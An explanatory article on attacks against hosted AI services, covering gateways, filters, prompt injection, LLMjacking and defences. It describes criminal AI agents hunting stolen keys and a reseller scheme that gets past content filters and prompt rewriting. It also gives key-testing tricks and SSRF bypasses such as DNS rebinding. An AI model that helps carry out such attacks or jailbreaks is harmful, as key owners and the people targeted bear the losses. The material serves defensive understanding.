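# External attacks on generative AI services, and the red-teaming and penetration testing that look for the weaknesses

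## How a hosted AI service is built and where outsiders can attack it

A hosted AI service is a generative model that runs on a provider's computers and is used over the internet. The model may produce images, sound or program code, but the most common kind is the large language model (LLM), which writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their models this way, and cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon offer models alongside their other services.

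Some attackers steal access to a hosted AI service because it costs money. Others want to make the model do work that the provider forbids, reach the documents and internal systems that companies connect to it, or copy the model itself, which is expensive to train. Providers and their customers try to find the weaknesses first by authorizing people to attack the service. Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets cybersecurity requirements for high-risk AI systems, which face the Act's strictest product requirements. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a catalogue of security controls that includes CA-8, which covers penetration testing. NIST control overlays each select and adapt such controls for one kind of system.

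More than one organisation usually runs a hosted AI service. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) observe in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI, that in generative AI different parties often collect the data, train the model, host it and build the application on top. Each party relies on checks that others perform.

### One request, from key to bill

When a shopper asks the support assistant on a shop's website about a late parcel, the shop's program sends the question to an endpoint, the network address that receives requests for a hosted model. The program also sends an API key, a secret string that identifies the shop as the paying customer. The provider treats anyone who has the key as the shop, so anyone who obtains a copy can use the model at the shop's expense unless the shop has added further restrictions.

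Larger customers often put an AI gateway between their applications and the models. This software passes requests to one or more models and often stores the keys for all of them. LiteLLM, a widely used gateway, gives each user, team or project a "virtual key" with its own permitted models, budget and rate limits. According to LiteLLM's *Life of a Request*, the gateway checks the key and the budget, then the rate limits, then chooses a provider and translates the request into that provider's format. An intruder in the gateway could read requests as they pass through and take the stored provider keys. The master key would be even more useful to an intruder because, according to LiteLLM's *Virtual Keys*, it is the administrator's key and can be used to create others.

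The quota check enforces a budget and limits requests and tokens per minute. It treats anyone who presents a key as its owner, so a thief can use up the owner's allowance. LiteLLM records spending and updates its rate-limit counts in the background, after returning the answer, so that database writes don't delay the request. A burst of simultaneous requests might therefore be accepted even after the first few have used up the budget, though how far they could exceed it would depend on the set-up.

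The input filter comes next. It is typically a separate model that classifies the text. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, which covers the Azure OpenAI service, describes classifiers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, each with four severity levels. Optional yes-or-no detectors look for jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to produce what its safeguards should refuse. If the filter blocks a prompt, the service returns an error. If the filter is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered, and an error message in the response is the only sign. A developer who doesn't check for that message will assume the text was filtered. An outsider who gets past the filter still has to get past the model's own safety training.

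The application places a system prompt ahead of the shopper's question, and the model receives both. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions, written by the shop's developer, about the assistant's job and its limits. (Many applications add it before the request leaves the customer's systems, so the order of steps varies.) The developer relies on the model to give these instructions more weight than whatever follows, which training encourages but nothing enforces. An outsider who overrides the system prompt can put the assistant to other uses, and one who extracts it learns business rules that the shop may have thought private.

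In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a store of texts for passages relevant to the question and adds these retrieved documents to the model's input. For the shop, they might include the parcel's record, the returns policy, and perhaps some product reviews. The shop trusts them as information, but anybody who can edit one can add text to the model's input. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the weaknesses of LLM applications to data and instructions arriving through the same channel. They compare this to SQL injection, an old flaw in which a website pastes a visitor's input into a database command and the database runs part of that input as code. The equivalent for language models is prompt injection, text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's or user's.

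The model stays on the provider's machines, and an outsider normally gets only its answers. How much those answers reveal depends on the endpoint. Some endpoints let the caller adjust the randomness of the output or favour particular tokens, and some return the probabilities that the model assigned to the candidate tokens. More informative answers can help with model extraction, which means using a model's answers to copy its abilities or recover its parameters (the numbers set during training). One way to copy abilities is distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. An attacker can also use an ordinary account to prepare attacks on other companies' applications, because many applications run on the same few models. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI from an American non-profit research organisation, warns that an attacker can find a jailbreak through the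 model's own endpoint and then use it against those applications.

If the assistant can issue refunds or look up orders, it is an agent, meaning that software turns the model's output into actions and repeatedly feeds the results back as further input. The shop is then treating generated text much as it would treat an employee's typing, so anyone who can steer that text gains the permissions of the tools. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of an attacker who gets an agent to run the attacker's own database queries. An application without an agent has the same kind of risk if the developer inserts the model's output into a web page or a command without a human check.

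An output filter classifies the model's answer, and its usefulness depends partly on how the answer is delivered. Microsoft's filter can normally withhold the whole answer if the shop's program waits for it to be complete, but if the program streams it piece by piece, the shopper already has the earlier pieces when the filter cuts off the rest.

The final steps are logging and billing. The provider counts tokens and charges the owner of the key. Logs can hold far more than token counts. AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* lists the full input and output, the time and the caller's identity as data that Amazon's Bedrock service can log. Customers have to switch this logging on, and it misses calls made through some of Bedrock's endpoints. A business without logs may first learn of a stolen key from its invoice, but one that keeps logs also has to protect the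 customer conversations stored in them.

### Four kinds of outsider

An external attacker is anyone outside the provider and its customer who uses the service without permission or against its terms, so the term covers people who have little in common.

When a thief uses a customer's key, the service works as designed. It accepts the request because the key is valid, and it bills the customer. Using someone else's paid access to a language model, mostly with stolen credentials, is usually called LLMjacking.

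An intruder attacks the software around the model: the gateway, the application, or the outside code that either one depends on. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a group called TeamPCP that began targeting AI environments and software dependencies as a way in. Attackers in these cases tried to move from the compromised AI software into the wider network, with aims that included ransomware and extortion, and such intruders may have no interest in the model itself.

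Some attackers are registered users who break the service's terms from legitimate accounts. They fit the definition awkwardly, because they may well be paying customers and are attackers only because of how they use their accounts. They may jailbreak the model, collect its answers to train a rival model, or evade usage limits. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that attackers register accounts automatically, exploit free trials and cycle between accounts to get anonymous access to premium models. It also observed the group APT45 sending thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and check that attack code for them worked.

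The last kind of outsider plants text and may never contact the service. They edit a web page, post a review or send an email, then wait for a model to process the text during someone else's session. The victim is often the user in that session, who asked an innocent question.

One person can play several of these roles. An intruder who steals the keys stored in a gateway is also a thief, and someone who buys those keys may then jailbreak the model on the victim's account. The attackers a company should worry about most depend on what it has built. Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Building Safe GenAI Applications*, a survey by AI staff at the bank Capital One, write that an LLM's exposure depends on the type of system, its infrastructure, the conversation history and access privileges. A plain chatbot with no retrieval or tools gives an attacker very little opportunity to plant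 text for the model to read, whereas anyone who knows the address can send text to an agent that processes incoming email.

NIST's taxonomy sorts attackers by capability rather than identity. In its terms, registered users and thieves have query access, the ability to send inputs and receive outputs. People who plant text have resource control, the ability to change documents or pages that the model reads while running. The taxonomy also includes control of the training data and control of the model. These two mostly concern tampering before a service opens, but a provider that lets customers train a model further on their own examples also gives registered users some control of the model.

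### What an attack damages

Vassilev and colleagues divide attacks on generative AI by the attacker's objective. They call the confidentiality category "privacy" and use for forbidden purposes "misuse enablement". The examples in the table apply their definitions to the shop's assistant.

| What suffers | What the attacker brings about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Other users lose timely and consistent access | Someone floods the assistant with requests that need heavy computation |
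| Integrity | The system works against its purpose and serves the attacker's | A planted review leads the assistant to recommend a fraudulent website |
| Confidentiality | The attacker obtains restricted information, such as training data, model weights or connected documents | The assistant discloses another shopper's address |
| Use for forbidden ends | The attacker gets round the owner's restrictions on output | A user has the assistant write malicious software |

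NIST added the misuse heading for generative models. Unlike the others, it covers attacks that harm third parties, while the service may work normally and its owner may lose nothing directly. The headings sort attacks by aim, so one technique can appear under several. NIST lists direct prompt injection, which the user types in, under all four headings, and indirect injection, which uses planted text, under at least three.

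The taxonomy covers attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning, so it leaves out stolen keys and gateway bugs, which also threaten hosted services. Its four headings still fit some of the consequences (a thief who exhausts a quota harms availability, for example), but none fits the victim's bill well. MITRE covers financial harm more directly, reserving the term "cost harvesting" for attackers who run up a victim's costs in order to hurt the victim. It classes attackers who want the computing power separately, as resource hijacking, which describes most LLMjacking.

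### ATLAS and the OWASP list

MITRE describes ATLAS as a living knowledge base of the tactics and techniques that adversaries use against AI systems, drawn from real attacks and from realistic demonstrations by security groups. It is modeled on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of ordinary computer intrusions. The July 2026 edition has sixteen tactics, which are stages or aims of an attack, such as reconnaissance, credential access and exfiltration. It rates the techniques under them as Feasible, Demonstrated or Realized. Model extraction and direct prompt injection are Realized, indirect injection and denial of service are Demonstrated, and cost harvesting is only Feasible. The ratings reflect how strong the evidence for a technique is, not how often it is used. They can also go out of date quickly. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026)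 reports a move to monthly releases and more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from a single project.

OWASP (2026), a non-profit known for its list of common flaws in web applications, ranks the ten most critical security risks for applications built on language models. Prompt injection comes first, followed by sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency, which means giving a model more power to act than its task requires. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists the rest as supply chain risks, data and model poisoning, unbounded consumption, misinformation, hidden context exposure, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings (the numerical form in which retrieval systems index text), and improper output handling. Misinformation can occur without an attacker. The list is for people who build applications. No entry is named for stolen credentials,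 and a company that worked through all ten could still have its keys stolen.

### Scans, penetration tests and red teams

A vulnerability scan identifies machines and their weaknesses, as in NIST's *Vulnerability Scanning* glossary entry, and is mostly automated. A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a defined system, to find weaknesses and show that an attacker could exploit them. A red-team exercise is an authorised simulation of an adversary pursuing a goal.

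At the shop, a scan might report that the gateway runs an outdated version. A penetration tester would use the flaw to reach the provider keys, perhaps by combining it with a second one. NIST's collected definitions of *penetration testing* include looking for combinations of vulnerabilities that give more access than any single one. A red team might aim to send refunds to an account it controls and choose its own route, through the gateway, a planted review or a member of staff. Before the test, the testers and the organisation agree in writing on what the testers may attack, how, when and within what limits. This agreement is called the rules of engagement.

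The term "red-teaming" has a second meaning in AI. NIST defines a *red team exercise* as an attempt, under real-world conditions, to compromise an organisation's missions or business processes. It defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as a structured effort to find flaws in an AI system, often in a controlled environment and together with its developers. Much of this work is adversarial probing of the model's behaviour. Testers often report the results as an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of attack goals, that succeed within a stated number of tries. A provider can therefore truthfully report extensive red-teaming of a model even if nobody has tried to break into the gateway in front of it.

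## Theft and resale of access to AI models

Someone with a working access key can use a hosted model at the key owner's expense without finding a flaw in the model or in the provider's computers. Owners often expose their keys by accident, and a thief who finds one can use the account or sell access to it.

Sysdig, a cloud security company, published its first report on LLMjacking in May 2024, which CTFIOT's *LLMjacking* reproduces. The researchers traced the requests on compromised accounts to a script that could check credentials for ten AI services, including those from OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Google. They also found signs of a reverse proxy, a server that accepts other people's requests and forwards them to the real service. This suggested to them that the thieves were making money from the access.

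At first, thieves used whatever models the victim had already enabled. By September 2024, they were trying to enable models themselves, according to Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking*. Sysdig estimated that an attack using Claude 3 Opus, then a leading model, could cost a victim more than $100,000 a day, nearly three times its earlier estimate. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) drew on investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, into cases where thieves had run up charges on that scale.

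### How keys leak

A program has to send its key with every request, so developers must store the key where the program can read it. If they write it into source code that they later publish, anyone who reads the code can see the key. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), from a lawsuit against an alleged ring of key thieves, describes tools that criminals have built to search code repositories for keys.

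A key deleted from code can still be stolen, because copies survive in the repository's history and in caches, as Heaton (2026) points out in *Someone will pay $60 a month for your AI key*. The key works until its owner changes it, which many owners never do. The security company Truffle Security tested credentials collected from public sources and found that 88% still worked, according to The Next Web's *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work*. The 768 keys in the title gave full control of corporate accounts at Amazon Web Services (AWS).

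An AWS key can be worth much more to a thief than a key from OpenAI or Anthropic, because it may open a whole cloud account, which can include stored files, servers and Bedrock, Amazon's service for selling access to models. In one case that Sysdig investigated, an intruder found AWS credentials in publicly readable storage and quickly gained wider permissions. The intruder then moved through 19 separate identities in the victim's environment, used Bedrock at the victim's expense and started servers with graphics processors for training models.

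Thieves also steal keys that have not been published. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, lists phishing and malware that collects saved credentials from infected computers among their methods. It is particularly worried about poisoned packages of reusable code, which developers build into their own programs. Some of these packages copy themselves into whatever the developer releases next and collect credentials from each computer they reach. Unit 42 thinks the credentials stolen in two such campaigns, Shai-Hulud and Miasma, could supply resellers for years.

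Stolen access also comes from companies that hold keys for many customers. In *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, Read and McCarthy (2026) counted at least nine such companies that disclosed security incidents in October 2026, and had added three more by November 3. They link the attacks to large-scale LLMjacking.

Some victims hand over access themselves. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) describes a fake portal for joining a group of AI users, run by attackers whom Google tracks as UNC6993. The page tricked visitors into pasting in a token from the real AI service. The service issues this token after a user logs in, so the thieves needed neither the password nor the code from the victim's phone.

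Stony Brook University researchers measured how quickly thieves find a leaked key. According to Heaton, they put working keys for AWS, OpenAI and Anthropic into 300 decoy container images, which are ready-to-run software packages, and placed the images on eight public registries without advertising them. A bot tested one AWS key 7.86 seconds after publication. The OpenAI keys went unused for weeks, and then somebody spent the balance in less than a day. The researchers suspect that thieves had checked the keys and resold them, and that the buyer didn't use them right away. An owner who sees no strange charges in the first week therefore can't conclude that nobody has found the key.

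### How thieves test a key

A newly found key may not work, or its account may have no credit, so thieves sort keys in bulk with automatic checkers. PromptRiskDB describes an LLMjacking case in which the attackers' checker reported whether a key was valid, which models it could reach and how much credit the account held. The attackers also looked up the quotas on the victim's services.

Attackers tested whether a cloud credential could call a particular model by sending a request with a deliberately invalid setting. A credential without permission produced an "access denied" error. Any other error suggested that the credential had permission and that only the setting was wrong. Because the model never produced an answer, the test added little or nothing to the bill.

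Another group asked for a one-token answer. Antipov (2026), in *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов* ("Half a million requests in eight hours"), explains that such a request confirms the key works while using almost no resources and causing no jump in activity. According to David, Google found that the victim's detection tools had missed these sweeps entirely.

Testing an AWS key takes longer, because a valid key doesn't necessarily have access to a model. The security company Entro deliberately leaked real AWS keys to study how attackers would use them. Entro's *LLMjacking in the Wild* reports a largely automated sequence in which bots confirmed that the keys worked, checked their permissions, listed the available models and tried to use them. Entro could observe more with real keys than with fake ones, because a bot can get further with a key that works. But the experiment only covered keys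 left in public, and thieves who take keys from a company's internal systems may behave differently.

If the account has no suitable model, a thief with enough permissions can add one. FortiGuard Labs, the research arm of the security company Fortinet, described an attacker who used an AWS key with full administrator rights to create a new user in the victim's account and subscribe to expensive models (summarised in Rankiteo's *AWS and Operation Bizarre Bazaar Victims*). In some cases attackers also created separate Bedrock keys as another way in. Companies that have never used AI are exposed too. In several of the Google cases, the victim had not activated the AI services before the thieves did, according to *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026).

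AI agents now do some of this work. Amazon's threat intelligence team set up decoy servers that looked like AI services and, between October 3 and November 5, 2026, received requests from criminals' agents that included the agents' notes. Heaton reports that these agents graded every stolen key by whether it worked and what it could reach, and gave a low grade to any key that had been public for more than 30 days. The criminals may assume that somebody else has already used up an old key, although Truffle Security found that most leaked credentials still work.

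### How a proxy pools stolen keys

A single stolen key is hard to sell as a reliable service because its owner may revoke it at any moment and its rate limit may be too low for more than a few buyers. A reverse proxy avoids both problems by combining many keys.

The seller gives the buyer a key, and the buyer sets a program to send requests to the seller's proxy instead of to the provider. For each request, the proxy checks the buyer's credit and replaces the buyer's key with a stolen one that can reach the requested model. It then forwards the request, returns the answer and deducts the usage from the buyer's credit. If the provider rejects one stolen key, the proxy can try another, and the buyer may never notice. The provider sees only a valid key and the proxy's network address, so it has little to connect the request with the person who wrote it.

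Resellers can use ordinary software, since legitimate AI gateways do much the same job. Unit 42 calls the resale services "transfer stations" and finds that many run on a few open-source programs, such as new-api and one-api. These programs rotate credentials, handle billing, choose a model and convert prompts into a common format. In some of Unit 42's cases, attackers connected stolen credentials to a transfer station within minutes, and the victim owed nearly a million dollars before anyone stopped the abuse.

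Google uses the name "LLM Mixers" for gateways that pool and resell stolen access. Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, reports that Google has begun to see some criminals specialise in breaking in and others in making money from the access. The same criminal therefore doesn't have to know how to break into a cloud account and also find customers.

### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

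Microsoft's lawsuit describes an earlier version of this trade in unusual detail. Microsoft accuses a group it calls Storm-2139 of running a service on stolen keys for Azure OpenAI, the Microsoft service that hosts OpenAI's models. The account below is Microsoft's.

In late July 2024, Microsoft noticed that somebody was using customers' keys to generate prohibited content. It found that the keys had been stolen from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, but it could not determine exactly how the thieves had obtained all of them.

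The complaint divides the participants into six people who supplied the infrastructure and seven who used it. One supplier controlled the website and code for an image-making program, and others had adapted a reverse proxy to work with the services of Google, Microsoft and other companies. Microsoft accuses four of the users of making harmful images, while the other three had apparently made nothing that broke its content rules.

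The image-making program let users send requests to OpenAI's DALL-E model through a simple form, without writing code. It passed each request to the reverse proxy, which sent it to Azure with a stolen key and returned the picture. The program also tried to stop Azure from rewriting prompts, a default safety measure for image requests, and showed users when the content filter had blocked a request. According to Microsoft, these features helped the defendants find ways around the filter. The system could also remove the hidden data that identified a picture as made with Azure OpenAI.

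Microsoft says the defendants generated thousands of harmful images, including misogynistic images and sexual images of celebrities who had not consented. A spending limit would have restricted the number of images, but even a few could seriously harm the people shown.

The original complaint identified the defendants only by number. Microsoft's amended complaint, filed on February 27, 2025, named four of them, who appeared to live in Iran, Hong Kong, the United Kingdom and Vietnam. Microsoft had also identified a person in Illinois. It dropped its claims against that person to avoid complications if criminal proceedings ran alongside the civil case, but kept the right to bring them again. Microsoft asked the court for damages and for orders to stop the scheme, relying partly on US computer-fraud law.

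### What stolen access sells for

Between December 2025 and January 2026, researchers at the company Pillar Security watched a campaign they named Operation Bizarre Bazaar. Their report, *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026), describes a supply chain with three parts. Bots scanned the internet for AI servers that didn't ask for a key or had weak protection. Computers tied to a marketplace then tested what the bots had found, usually two to eight hours later. The marketplace advertised access to more than 30 model providers at 40 to 60% below list price, found customers on Discord and Telegram, and took payment in cryptocurrency or through PayPal.

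Many of the targets were models that companies ran on their own servers. A thief who finds one can use the owner's computing power without stealing a key.

Pillar's decoy servers recorded 35,000 attack sessions, or 972 a day on average. Because the targets were decoys, this count doesn't measure how many real companies lost anything. It also seems to cover more than one campaign, so the share that belongs to Operation Bizarre Bazaar is uncertain. By late January, 60% of the attack traffic came from what Cohen and Fogel consider a separate group, which was looking for servers that connect models to files, databases and other tools.

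Buyers who get a 40 to 60% discount still pay by use. Jet Night, a service described in the Google report, instead sold supposedly unlimited access to leading models for about $60 a month. Google believes the service ran on stolen keys. In one incident, an attacker used stolen keys to send more than 500,000 requests in less than eight hours, and the victim bore almost $1 million of Jet Night's costs.

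The attacker averaged at least 17 requests a second over the eight hours. If the whole million came from those requests, each one cost about $2. That is high for one request and would suggest very long inputs or answers, which coding agents often produce. But the accounts of the case don't make clear whether the bill and the eight hours cover the same period. Google describes charges above $100,000 in a single day and totals that reached $1 million "before access was revoked", which could mean several days of use and an average of less than $2 per request.

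The comparison with the subscription price is more reliable. Almost $1 million equals a month's fees from about 16,000 subscribers at $60 each. Jet Night could hardly offer such a plan if it paid for the models itself. Heaton adds that the service admitted on its public channel that it had outages. Google thinks these happened when victims noticed the abuse and revoked their keys.

Requests can arrive much faster than in the Jet Night case. The security company CrowdStrike reported a case in May 2026 with nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. That is roughly 1,600 a second, almost a hundred times Jet Night's minimum rate.

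The victims in Google's cases were financial services, retail, technology and transport organisations in North America, South America and the Asia-Pacific region. Google expects criminals to favour LLMjacking over cryptojacking, the secret use of other people's computers to produce cryptocurrency. Cryptojacking usually costs a victim money gradually, while a stolen model key can produce a very large bill within hours. Sellers of stolen model access also have customers waiting for it.

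These figures come mostly from companies that investigate break-ins or sell protection against them. They hear about the worst cases, so a typical theft may well be much smaller. The reports still show that losses of this size occur and that thieves have a regular way to make money from stolen keys.

### Who buys it

Many buyers want ordinary help from a model at a lower price. Unit 42 says that users of transfer stations are often developers looking for cheap access, and that providers' regional sales restrictions add to the demand. In 2024, Sysdig found a similar market among people banned by a provider and customers in sanctioned countries.

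The operator of a proxy that sells cheap access can read every prompt a buyer sends and every answer that comes back. For a developer, these may include a company's source code and passwords. Unit 42 also warns that a transfer station may send requests to a worse model than the one advertised.

Other buyers want a model without its usual restrictions. Permiso, another cloud security company, set up a decoy Bedrock account and watched hijackers use it to run chatbots for sexual role-play. SC Media's *‘LLM hijacking’ of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers* reports that the hijackers had jailbroken the underlying models, so the people chatting didn't need to know how to do it themselves.

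A seller can build an "uncensored" AI product in this way without training a model. The product consists of a commercial model, a stolen key and jailbreaking instructions that the seller's software adds to each request. It stops working if the provider blocks the jailbreak or the key's owner revokes the key, and the seller then has to replace the part that failed. The service in the Storm-2139 case similarly combined stolen access with software for getting past the content filter.

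Attackers also use stolen keys to run further attacks. The agents that Amazon watched were built on ARTEX, an open-source AI tool for security testing. The FBI said that ARTEX had helped some attackers go "from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours". In the largest campaign, according to Heaton, the agents ran on models accessed with stolen keys and looked for more keys. The price of a model, which might otherwise limit how many agents these attackers could run, hardly matters to them. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, warned of "a deluge of cheap, autonomous attacks" if companies fail to protect their access.

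Unit 42 suggests that states could use transfer stations to train their own models on the outputs of better ones. Sysdig points out that buyers of stolen cloud credentials may also be targeting the victim's other systems, so an unusual AI bill could be the first visible sign of a larger break-in.

### Free accounts as a source of access

Attackers can get much the same anonymous access without stealing a key by using automated sign-ups and free trials, as Google's threat analysts described in May 2026.

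Each free account comes with a small allowance. A script can open many accounts and collect their keys, and a proxy can spread requests across them so that none exceeds its limit. If the provider closes one account, the operation loses little capacity and the script can open another.

*How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference*, by the security company Intezer, finds that most major providers have a permanent free tier that requires only a disposable email address. A few services accept requests without credentials. Public lists of these offers are useful to students and hobbyists, but they also make the offers easy for attackers to find. Intezer argues that pooling these offers gives an attacker unlimited free tokens. This is probably an overstatement, because free tiers tend to have tight limits and may exclude the most expensive models. An attacker would need a very large pool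 to match what Jet Night took from one victim.

With pooled accounts, the provider bears the cost and no customer receives an unexpected bill, so the provider has to spot the abuse itself. Each account may look harmless, but the provider can look for accounts that share network addresses, payment details or unusual patterns of prompts. It can also ask new users for a phone number or bank card, though that makes signing up harder for honest people too. A very low price doesn't prove that a seller uses stolen keys, since the access may come from thousands of free trials.

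### Limiting what a thief can spend

Unit 42 recommends replacing long-term keys with short-lived credentials, which expire automatically after a set time. This would make most old leaks harmless, including keys left for years in a repository's history, and a stolen key that took weeks to sell would expire before the sale. Short-lived credentials do much less against a thief who acts quickly. Heaton cites a Microsoft case in which an attacker's AI agent began looking for a secret and, five minutes later, was copying data from the place where the victim kept its cloud keys. Many temporary credentials last longer than five minutes. They also fail if the thief has enough permissions to issue new ones.

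Narrow permissions limit what a thief can do with a stolen key. In the Stony Brook experiment, thieves drained some of the unrestricted AI keys but none of the restricted ones. This suggests that restrictions help, though the thieves may simply have preferred the more useful keys. Google advises companies to deny programs every permission they don't need, including access to models. That would have protected the victims who had never used AI services, provided that the thief could not use the stolen credential to change its permissions. A company can also restrict a key to certain models and, where the provider allows it, to requests from the company's own network. The network restriction especially hinders resellers, because their requests come from the proxy's address.

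A key must still allow the use it was issued for, so someone who steals a support chatbot's key can request as much text from its model as the limits allow. A spending cap, which cuts off service at a set amount, limits how much the owner can lose. Heaton recommends a hard limit or prepaid credit wherever the provider offers either, but according to Unit 42, many providers bill for usage afterwards and set no limit by default.

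When a thief reaches a spending cap, the owner's application stops too, so a company may prefer a separate cap for each application to one for the whole account. A sudden burst of requests might also exceed the cap if the gateway counts spending late, as LiteLLM does. A thief who has taken over an administrator's account can remove the cap. Unit 42 reports that attackers with privileged developer accounts can lift billing limits and switch off alerts and logging, which is a good reason to keep those permissions off the accounts that developers use every day.

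After a billing alert is sent, the spending continues until somebody reads it, works out what is happening and revokes the key. At $100,000 a day, a thief would run up about $33,000 in charges if an alert arrived at midnight and went unread until eight in the morning. At 17 requests a second and $2 a request, a thief would use up a $1,000 monthly budget in half a minute. In the CrowdStrike case, the burst of requests would have been over before most people had opened the message. The alert may arrive even later if the provider updates its billing figures only every few hours.

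Alerts about unusual activity can arrive earlier, because thieves usually test and prepare an account before they spend much. Sugue reports Google's advice to treat any unauthorised activation of an AI service as a critical security incident. Antipov adds single-token test requests to the warning signs, and Heaton adds new keys and new service accounts, which are accounts for programs. Alerts that track each account separately can miss a careful thief. One attacker kept creating and deleting short-lived service accounts, a method Google calls "burn and rotate", while watching the victim's billing page to see how much the abuse had cost. A company would have to add up the use of all its accounts to see the full pattern.

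Once a key has leaked, the owner should revoke it before investigating, since an attacker can keep running up charges during the investigation. AWS restricts keys that it detects as leaked, but The Next Web reports that an attacker can still do considerable damage with them. Revoking the original key may not be enough. Attackers in the Google cases kept their access by creating hidden accounts and adding their own login keys, and one disguised such an account as an internal billing tool. Unit 42 says that victims have very little chance of recovering the money, and that the bill can bankrupt a small business.

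## Break-ins through the software around the model

A hosted model depends on ordinary software: the program that serves it, the gateway in front of it, the code packages inside both, and the features that fetch files and web pages for it. This software has the same kinds of weaknesses as other software on the internet. An intruder who exploits one of these weaknesses can gain far more than a thief with a single leaked key, because these programs often hold credentials for many services.

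### Model servers without a password

A company that doesn't want to pay a provider for each request can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published its parameters, and run it on its own servers. Developers wrote some of the software for this to run on a single researcher's computer, so it may answer any request without requiring a key. This is harmless while only the researcher can reach the machine, but becomes a problem when somebody opens it to the internet, perhaps so that colleagues can use it from home, or when a firewall rule lets in more traffic than its author intended.

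The bots in Operation Bizarre Bazaar searched for servers of this kind. Anyone who reaches one can use the owner's computing power and, depending on the software, may be able to list, delete or replace the models. If the serving program also has a flaw that lets a request run commands, the intruder gets control of the machine, along with any passwords and network connections it has. Requiring a key keeps out most strangers, but it doesn't help if an attacker can exploit the flaw before the program checks the key. It is safer to also keep the server on a private network and to check from outside which of the company's addresses respond.

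### Gateways that hold many keys

A gateway's virtual key is still subject to its budget after it is stolen, but an attacker who steals the provider key behind it can go directly to the provider and bypass the gateway's budgets and logs.

A gateway can leak API keys without a break-in. LiteLLM (2026) describes a March 2026 bug in how its gateway recorded the results of guardrails, the checks that customers add to screen requests. If a customer's guardrail returned the whole request, the gateway could copy the request's headers, including API keys in plain text, into its spending logs and monitoring data. Anyone with access to the monitoring system could read them. Companies often give more people access to their monitoring tools than to the gateway, so an intruder might find the keys more easily there.

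The models behind a gateway can also be useful to an intruder. Google Threat Intelligence Group warns that attackers inside an organisation could use its internal models and tools to find and remove sensitive information at scale, or to work out how to move deeper into the network. For example, an internal assistant that can search every company document would help an intruder find sensitive files faster.

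### Server-side request forgery

Many AI services fetch web pages for their users. When a user pastes in a link and asks for a summary, one of the provider's servers downloads the page. In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker supplies an address that they can't reach but the server can, and the server fetches it from inside the provider's network.

The most valuable target is often the cloud metadata service. A program running on a cloud server can get temporary credentials from this internal service, so developers don't have to store a permanent key on the machine. The older version of Amazon's service answers any simple request from the server, on the assumption that only the owner's programs can send one. SSRF lets an attacker send one too, through the server's fetching feature. If that feature shows the attacker what it downloaded, the attacker can read the credentials and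 use them from another computer until they expire.

A developer can block internal addresses, but an attacker can easily get around a check of the link alone. The link may lead to a public page that redirects the server to an internal one. In DNS rebinding, the attacker controls a domain name and points it to a public machine during the check, then to an internal one during the download. The developer therefore has to check the IP address the server actually connects to, and repeat the check after every redirect.

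ThreatRoundup's *One Prompt, 276 Tasks* (2026) also advises companies on AWS to require IMDSv2, the newer version of the metadata service. IMDSv2 makes a program obtain a session token with a special kind of request before asking for credentials. Most page-fetching features can't send that kind of request, so an attacker who controls only the link can't get credentials through them. Narrow permissions limit the damage if both defences fail.

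The model in an AI agent may choose which addresses to fetch. An attacker could then supply an internal address through text planted in a web page, and wouldn't need an account.

### Requests that exhaust a service

Requests to the same model can differ greatly in cost. If a provider charges $10 per million output tokens, a 200-token answer costs a fifth of a cent and a 50,000-token answer costs 50 cents. Under a limit of 60 requests a minute, an attacker could run up $7.20 an hour with the short answers or $1,800 with the long ones. Very long inputs also raise the cost, and an agent can multiply it by calling the model again after each step.

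In a resource exhaustion attack, the attacker sends long or numerous requests to a model. On a company's own servers, long requests occupy graphics processor memory until they finish, so other users have to wait. With a commercial provider, the attacker may use up the customer's allowance of tokens per minute, so that real users receive errors, or may inflate the customer's bill. The attacker doesn't need a stolen key if the customer has put a chatbot on a public website.

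Limits work better when they count tokens as well as requests, and when they apply to each user separately. A developer can also cap the length of an answer, the number of steps an agent may take and how long it may run. These caps will sometimes cut off a legitimate job, such as analyzing a long contract, so a service may need higher limits for known users.

A bug in the software around a model can quickly multiply costs. In July 2026, one at LiteLLM interfered with prompt caching, in which a provider keeps the processed opening of a long conversation and charges less to reuse it. For customers who reported the problem, the share of requests that could reuse stored text fell from about 90% to between 25% and 45%, and LiteLLM found that teams' daily spending doubled or tripled for the same work. The answers were still correct, so the fault showed up only in the cache figures and the bill.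 An attacker who ran up costs with plausible requests could be just as hard to notice.

The other accident took down a service in September 2026. A customer's gateway kept retrying requests to a failing provider while it was also cut off from a data store. A recent change caused the gateway's record of failed attempts to roughly double in size with each retry. One process grew to 61 gigabytes of memory, and users received thousands of errors before the customer recovered. An outsider would have struggled to cause both failures, but testers have good reason to check how a gateway behaves when the systems behind it stop responding.

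### How attackers poisoned LiteLLM in March 2026

In a supply-chain attack, an intruder alters a package of reusable code and waits for its users to install it. The attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, a tool developers use to scan their software for security flaws.

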